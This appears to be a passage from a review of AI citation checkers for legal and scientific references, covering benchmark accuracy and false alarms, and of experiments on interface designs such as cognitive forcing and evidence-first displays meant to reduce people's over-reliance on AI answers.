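Some false alarms occur because the checker cannot look up the case. CourtListener lacked about one in ten (2,854 of 27,949) of the distinct citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from the briefs. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The researchers planted no errors in the missing citations, so any flag on one was a false alarm. Of the 132 in the test set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%, GPT-5 25.0% and Opus 4.8 about 11%.

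The stronger models did better partly because they searched outside CourtListener. GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, there, but it found a federal court document on the web that cited the case and accepted the case as real. Such a document is good evidence when the brief being checked predates ChatGPT, but weaker evidence when the brief is new, because another filing might contain the same invented citation.

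Claude Code instead searched for the content of the opinion, without confirming the Westlaw number. That avoids false alarms but could miss an error like the one in the Pennsylvania filing that cited *Tinch* with another case's Westlaw number.

Page numbers are a separate problem because the official ones often come from commercial publishers. Liu and colleagues report in their blog post that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pincites, which they attribute to a lack of access rather than the model's ability. But access cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers planted errors only in citations that CourtListener could find, and only 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved lacked page numbers or usable text. If that were the only obstacle, recall should have been closer to 80%, but recall in the paper was 52.8%.

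GPT-5 also reached its limit of 30 actions in 29.5% of the excerpts, which accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. It often wasted actions repeating lookups that had already failed. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. At GPT-5's average rate, checking that brief would take over 4,000 actions. A higher limit would help with this problem, but it wouldn't give GPT-5 access to paywalled sources.

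Better access would help people as well as software. PACER, the official system for US federal court records, charges by the page, and a search in a commercial database can cost up to $100. People representing themselves are least able to pay. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers every jurisdiction, and a tribunal in Ontario could reasonably expect a litigant to do "a simple search on CanLII". But CanLII does not allow automated agents, so a free checker could not use it.

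A lawyer who uses a checker built on CourtListener would still need a citator, even if the database held every opinion, because CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law.

### Checkers for scientific references

Academic conferences face the same problem, and the evidence on their checkers covers more models. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references with 14 types of error, such as swapped authors or a title that differs by a word or two. The benchmark checks only whether a reference's details are right, not whether the paper supports the claim, so it is closer to a citation lookup than to the whole of LePhantomCite.

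The table shows some of the results. "From memory" means that the model had no access to a database. The last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that 2% of references are false, a rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference.

| Checker | Errors flagged | Right references flagged | Flags that are correct if 2% of references are false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
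| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it find more errors but also caused more false alarms. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, even though each database lacks many real papers. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have made the same mistake with cases missing from CourtListener.

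In the better arrangement shown in the last row, a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model with lookup tools. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound. But the same approach could work in law, where a database lookup can confirm whether most cited sources exist with little computation, leaving the agent more time to check quotations and holdings.

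Many models also flag papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, while Opus 4.7 flagged 7.3%. A checker that relies on memory could similarly flag real court decisions that are recent.

Accuracy figures can go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the real references in a test set in May 2026 and 15.4% of the same references in September. The researchers attribute such changes to drift in the online services that run the models. A firm that tested a checker in spring could therefore get about twice as many false alarms by autumn.

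Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that flagging a citation means accusing a named author. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions automatically and rejected papers with confirmed fake citations, but reported a significant rate of false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts explore similar screening when people file documents. A clerk would need to confirm each flag before a judge acted on it, particularly if the filer could not afford to prove that a paywalled case exists.

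Software that checks whether a source supports a claim also raises false alarms, even when it has the right documents. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested an automatic checker on medical answers. In the best of four set-ups, 50.6% of the checker's flags marked actual hallucinations, and it caught 47 of the 59 entries that contained one.

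### Commercial checkers

Lawyers have many products but little independent evidence for comparing them. Black lists seven in *Fighting Hallucinations*, from free lookup tools to BriefCatch RealityCheck, which combines a database search with AI analysis of quotations and holdings. The list gives no accuracy figures. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* that Filevine launched a citator and brief checker in September 2026, and that its chief executive says the tools perform at least as well as the leading citators.

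Vendors could run their products on LePhantomCite, and Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use it to audit checkers before buying them. Until vendors do, Ambrogi's small trial of CiteCheck AI is more informative than most marketing, because he knew which citations were fake. Any firm could repeat the trial by planting fake citations in an old brief, along with false quotations and holdings if the product claims to detect them.

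Lawyers may also want to check their opponents' citations. Black describes *Landberg v. City of New York*, in which an appeals judge criticised a lawyer for not telling the court about false citations in the other side's brief.

### Whether a clean report makes lawyers read less

Vendors market these tools for reassurance as well as error detection. LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025) describes a report meant to give law firm partners documented assurance before they sign a brief. A partner who has this report might sign without reading the cases, or without asking whether anyone else has.

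No published experiment appears to have tested whether a clean report makes lawyers read less, and the evidence from court is only suggestive. National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025) describes a lawyer who had used Lexis's cite-checking tool, among others, on a brief in which the citations of all nine cases were wrong. Judge Amit Mehta called the failure to verify them reckless. The tools did not prevent the errors, perhaps because they missed them, or because the lawyer ignored their warnings or added text after running them. State Farm's lawyer is a clearer example of misplaced reassurance, since she relied on an automatic check that did not exist.

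Studies of other tasks give some reason for concern. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of automated fact-checking, cites studies that found people were worse at telling true claims from false ones after a language model had helped them check. In the CSIRO experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw an AI's explanation missed more errors than those who saw source text. A report that flags no problems gives the reader even less to examine than an explanation does.

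The rule for when a check is worth doing also predicts that lawyers would read less if they used a checker. Suppose again that reading a cited case takes 12 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error wastes ten hours. If 3% of citations are false, reading a case saves 14.4 minutes on average, which is more than the 12 minutes it takes. If a checker as good as Opus 4.8 doesn't flag a citation, the chance that it is false falls to 1.2%. Reading the case then saves only about six minutes, so a lawyer who follows the rule will read only the flagged cases.

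| What the lawyer does with 100 citations, three of them false | Hours spent reading | Errors left in the brief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads nothing and uses no checker | 0 | 3.0 |
| Uses the checker and reads only the flagged cases | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Reads every case | 20 | 0.6 |

The checker halves the errors of a lawyer who would otherwise have read none of the cases. If a careful lawyer stops reading unflagged cases because of it, the errors that remain more than double. That lawyer still saves about 18 hours of reading and loses an average of about nine hours to the extra errors, so relying on the checker can look sensible.

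The trade-off looks worse if the client or the court also bears the loss, and it would not satisfy the Tenth Circuit's new rule on human verification. A lawyer there could still use a checker to decide which cases to read first, or to catch mistakes after reading them all.

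## Design guidance and how far experiments support it

A lawyer who uses a citation checker still has to judge its warnings and find what it missed. How well people do this depends partly on how a tool presents its answers. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, also issued as the report *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025), gives designers three goals: help users understand what mistakes the system makes, notice when an answer needs checking, and check it with little effort. The advice is for systems that base their answers on a reliable source, so it applies to legal research assistants.

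Microsoft tells product teams to begin by estimating how often the system errs, how much harm a missed error would do, and which users are least likely to notice one. It also warns that many remedies can backfire, so teams should test them with users. The table lists Microsoft's main suggestions as interface features, with the experimental evidence on each.

| What a designer could build | Status | Deciding evidence |
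| --- | --- | --- |
| A source passage beside each statement | Supported | In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with passages caught more errors than people with an AI explanation |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | Contested | Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers in the study by Kim and colleagues, but helped with self-contained logic questions in the study by Cohen and colleagues |
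| Hedges or marks on doubtful statements | Contested | Poelitz and colleagues found that hedges helped when placed on known errors, but not when they followed the model's own uncertainty |
| An AI critique of the answer | Contested | In the study by Si and colleagues, two-sided arguments helped readers where the AI was wrong and hurt them where it was right |
| A step that makes users think before accepting an answer | Contested | It reduced over-reliance on a simulated AI, but results with language models are mixed |
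| A diagram of how the system reached its answer | Contested | Practitioners liked such diagrams but tended to trust the wrong answers shown with them |
| An opening screen on the system's typical mistakes and their frequency | Untested alone | Qazi and colleagues showed physicians an accuracy figure only together with a traffic light |
| A confirmation step before the user can act | Untested alone | Chanda and colleagues made every physician rate the passages first, so there was no group without the step |

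Even the supported feature has limits, because passages do not reveal omissions and can seem to support a wrong answer.

The American Bar Association's opinion and the Tenth Circuit's new rule address lawyers rather than designers. Designers could still support a rule that requires human verification by logging who opened each cited decision. A partner could then use the log to find cited decisions that nobody had opened.

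### The original experiment on cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes users think or commit to a judgement before they can accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis interrupt a doctor's first guess. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people seldom examine each AI explanation and instead form a general view of whether to follow the AI.

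Their results come from 199 American crowdworkers who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

Each participant tried two designs. In some, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. Three forcing designs showed the same explanation later:

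- **On demand:** when the participant clicked a button.
- **Update:** after the participant had made a first decision, which they could then change.
- **Wait:** after a 30-second delay.

| Share of decisions | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
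| Right ingredient and best replacement where the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance on the AI from 64% to 48% when people chose an ingredient, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. On the full task, which also included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives designers little reason to prefer one.

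Accuracy across all meals was about the same with and without forcing, which suggests that forcing also led people to miss some answers they would otherwise have got right. If the AI was right on 75% of the meals, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient on about 72% of those meals with immediate explanations and 67% with forcing, a drop of about five points. On the meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy by 19 points.

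If the mistakes that forcing prevents are as harmful as those it causes, forcing is worthwhile only when the AI is wrong more than about 20% of the time (where 19*q* = 5(1 − *q*)). If they are ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 3%. These estimates are rough because the five-point loss comes from rounded averages.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The evidence for this is weaker than the claim suggests. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not trust them significantly less, and their willingness to use them did not differ significantly. The claim rests mainly on correlations: people who trusted or liked a system more did worse where its AI was wrong. Perhaps they liked it because they were not checking very hard.

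Forcing helped participants more if they enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved these participants' results on the full task, but not the other participants' results. Both groups got better at choosing the ingredient.

### Forcing steps with language models

Someone editing AI text can keep part of it, unlike someone choosing an ingredient, who either follows the AI or doesn't. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) studied this with 34 employees of a large company. Each edited AI answers to eight questions about company policy, such as the rules on personal leave, and could consult the relevant document. Four of the answers were hallucinated. They came from versions of Flan-T5-XXL, a far weaker model than current ones.

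One group had to write an answer before seeing the AI's, and another had to read the document first. A third group saw highlights on the sentences most similar to the AI's answer, which guided their attention more than it forced them to take an extra step. All participants had their group's aid in half of the tasks.

The aids improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from hallucinations. Some employees wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Employees who had to write first in some tasks also used more of the AI's text in the other tasks, perhaps to make up for the earlier effort. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites this study for the claim that forcing can worsen automation bias. That claim is too strong, because average quality improved, but the added text shows that people do not always stand by an answer they wrote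 first.

In a larger experiment reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric settings. The failure was clearest among people who least enjoyed effortful thinking.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing questions about an AI's plan for a piece of writing. The 214 participants, recruited through Prolific, reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five tasks, including summarising a news article and reorganising council minutes. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

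Before giving a final judgement, one group had to identify what the AI had assumed in at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People asked about assumptions over-relied least, and those asked what would happen if a step failed over-relied most. That difference was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group, which used the ordinary interface. The abstract's conclusion that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" therefore holds only in comparison with the forcing question about a failed step.

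A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, makes the result harder to interpret. The odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumptions question as in the control group. This analysis also reverses the order of all four groups and the finding that people did worse on tasks with planted flaws, yet Ghosh and colleagues describe the order as consistent with their main results. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model was set up to predict inaccurate rather than accurate feedback. If so, the assumptions question did work better than the control, but Ghosh and colleagues would need to confirm this before a designer could rely on it.

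In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some participants to return to source material they had skipped. One realised that the AI's plan relied on information the task had not supplied. Another found the question about a failed step "more mental work than I expected".

### What a forcing step costs

A forcing step takes time on every answer but can prevent harm only on the wrong ones. Suppose it takes 30 seconds and stops users from accepting 16% of the wrong answers, the reduction Buçinca and colleagues found for the choice of ingredient. If a missed error wastes ten hours, the step saves 96 minutes per wrong answer on average (0.16 × 600), so it saves time overall when more than about 0.5% of answers are wrong. If a missed error wastes one hour, the threshold is about 5%.

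These thresholds don't count right answers that users reject because of the step, and they depend on the step still working after users have seen it hundreds of times. Even so, they are a reason to put the step where errors do the most harm. A legal tool could let lawyers explore a question freely, then ask for their judgement only when they copy a statement into a court filing. Lawyers would then also be less tempted to switch to a tool without the step.

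### Showing the evidence before the answer

A delay is less irritating if the user has something useful to read in the meantime. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a tool for food scientists. The tool searches FoodAtlas, a knowledge graph (a database that stores facts as links between things). One path links oat bran to linoleic acid, which it contains, and linoleic acid to high cholesterol, with which it is negatively correlated. Software extracted the links in FoodAtlas from more than 155,000 scientific papers, so some links are wrong.

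A scientist uses VArify in this order:

1. The scientist asks a question. GPT-4o splits it into smaller questions and retrieves matching facts from the graph.
2. VArify shows a short AI-written summary of those facts but hides the answer. A diagram beside it arranges the diseases, chemicals and foods in three columns and draws the links between them.
3. The scientist can click on an item to see its links and, for links taken from papers, the supporting sentence.
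4. The scientist ticks a box to certify having reviewed the evidence, and the answer appears. Names in the answer link to their places in the diagram.
5. Another panel shows the smaller questions and how VArify matched each term to the database. The scientist can correct a match, remove irrelevant evidence and generate a new answer.

The design was based on a study of five graduate students who used a chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The researchers had tampered with the system, for instance by reversing the meaning of positive and negative correlations. The students tended to read the answer first and then look for table entries that matched it. One accepted answers that "looked generic enough".

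Six food scientists then tried VArify on three questions each, with no planted errors. One noticed that a question about heart disease had returned little evidence, and found that the system had matched the term to "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. Correcting the match brought up more evidence. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, a compound from turmeric, and opened the source, which described an experiment where researchers had injected curcumin into blueberries.

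Both discoveries began with an expert's suspicion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that if the retrieved evidence omits a fact the user doesn't already know, nothing on the screen will reveal the omission. A user could miss an unfamiliar exception to a legal rule for the same reason.

Participants had mixed reactions to the hidden answer. One looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box, as intended. Another found the delay confusing because the summary did not seem related to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. The summary could also mislead users because GPT-4o wrote it and might have left out or distorted some of the evidence.

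The VArify study had no comparison group and did not measure error detection. Lee and colleagues state that it does not show that VArify improves verification or reduces over-reliance. VArify remains a promising design to test, particularly because it lets users see and correct a bad search before they judge the resulting answer.

### Diagrams that made wrong answers convincing

VArify's designers had reason to be careful with diagrams. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) tested LinkQ, which turns a question into a database query and shows the query as a diagram. Another diagram shows which stage the system has reached. All 14 participants had experience with knowledge graphs and language models, and eight rated themselves as experts on knowledge graphs.

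The researchers told participants that LinkQ made mistakes, demonstrated one, and put warning icons beside AI-written content. They also chose some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. Participants, including experts, still often trusted its wrong answers. When LinkQ reported that *Gladiator* had won the Oscar for best picture in 2023, one participant wondered whether the sequel had won. When it wrongly found no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported product probably had none.

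Experts inspected the query carefully, and if it looked as they expected, they tended to believe the result. One was certain, before running the query, that the answer would be right. But a sensible-looking query can still return a wrong answer, for instance if the database is incomplete. The diagram showed how LinkQ had searched, which is weaker evidence than a source that confirms the result. Half the participants checked sources, for example by opening a tennis player's page to confirm a Wimbledon title.

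Li and colleagues blame the diagrams, especially the popular one showing the system's progress, for participants' trust in wrong answers. They base this on what participants said while working and afterwards. Everyone had the diagrams, so the study cannot show how many wrong answers the same people would have trusted without them. It does show that a warning and relevant expertise were not enough to prevent misplaced trust. A legal assistant that displays its research steps could create the same false confidence if lawyers treat a sensible search as proof of a correct answer.

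### When errors are rare

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which the AI made many errors. In the experiments by Buçinca, Irons, Kim, Ashktorab and their colleagues, the AI was wrong between a quarter and half of the time, far more often than a good system is.

Researchers plant many wrong answers in experiments so that they can collect fewer judgements overall. To observe 200 judgements of wrong answers, they need about 670 judgements in total if 30% of answers are wrong, but 10,000 if 2% are.

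People checking AI answers may well miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as the human inspectors mentioned in *Flow-by-Flow* do. Microsoft warns that rare mistakes "might be harder to detect", but the experiments above did not vary the error rate, so they cannot show how large the effect is. A direct test would give two similar groups the same wrong answers, mixed with few right answers for one group and many for the other.

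False alarms by people, like those by citation checkers, also matter more when errors are rare. If a tool was wrong 2% of the time and readers judged 100 of its answers as accurately as the CSIRO passage group did, they would reject between one and two wrong answers and about 16 right ones. Users whose doubts kept proving unfounded might reasonably stop checking.

One possible remedy is to plant known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work. Suppose the software adds five false citations to a copy of a brief, and the reviewer catches four of them, along with two real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 80% of them, so the brief probably had about 2.5 real errors (2 ÷ 0.8), of which about 0.5 remain.

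A reviewer who catches four of five planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%, so five errors are too few to trust the result. If the reviewer caught 40 of 50 over many briefs, the range would narrow to about 66% to 90%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, because testing with invented cases would reveal little about whether the reviewer notices a reversed holding. The software must remove every planted error before filing, or it could put a fake case before a court.

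Planting errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but then the measured rate would not apply to work without planted errors. The approach therefore needs a trial that also measures real errors.

Sampling is simpler. A firm could choose citations at random and have someone read every cited source in full. If 30 citations contain no errors, the firm can be 95% confident only that the tool's true error rate is below about 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, it would need about 300 citations without an error. Sampling can help a firm estimate how reliable a tool is and correct lawyers' guesses about it, but it cannot show that the unread citations in a particular brief are correct.

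### Checking a document an agent has written

An agent that researches a question and delivers a finished memo gives the user much more to check at once. If a memo makes 200 factual claims and each has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, it will contain three errors on average and at least one about 95% of the time. Checking every claim at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. A forcing step that requires the user to judge whether the whole memo is right would be nearly useless, because the sensible answer is almost always no.

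But errors in such a memo may not be independent. Suppose an agent assumes that a landlord knew the tenant's new address and builds 20 pages on that. Each citation could support its sentence while the memo answers the wrong question. Checking a random sample of citations would miss the problem, but a lawyer who read a list of the agent's assumptions could find it in a minute.

The best argument for reviewing the plan as well as the finished text is that the plan is shorter. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the plans for the four main tasks had six steps each, while the drafts were up to 651 words long. Yet only four of the 12 people they interviewed read the plan first, and five concentrated on the draft. Seven did not look at the source material until the AI had produced its output.

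The experiment does not show that approving a plan makes a document safe. The researchers put every planted flaw in the plan and kept the draft consistent with it, but a real agent can follow a good plan and still misread a case. The drafts were also far shorter than a legal brief. To test long documents, researchers could plant some errors in the plan and others only in the text, then compare reviewing at the end with reviewing at several stages.

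Until such tests exist, a cautious design would have the agent stop at points where a mistake is still easy to correct. It could show the lawyer its assumptions before starting research, and the authorities and passages it plans to rely on before drafting. The finished document would link each statement to its supporting passage and mark any statement without one. If the lawyer later corrected an assumption, the system would mark all the text that depended on it as unchecked, since regenerated text may contain new errors.

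Microsoft considers the risk of over-reliance higher when AI can act without giving the user a chance to review its output. An agent should therefore not be able to file or send a document itself. The person approving the document also needs to see which statements nobody has checked, because it is easy to click a single approval button at the end of a 20-page memo without checking the contents.
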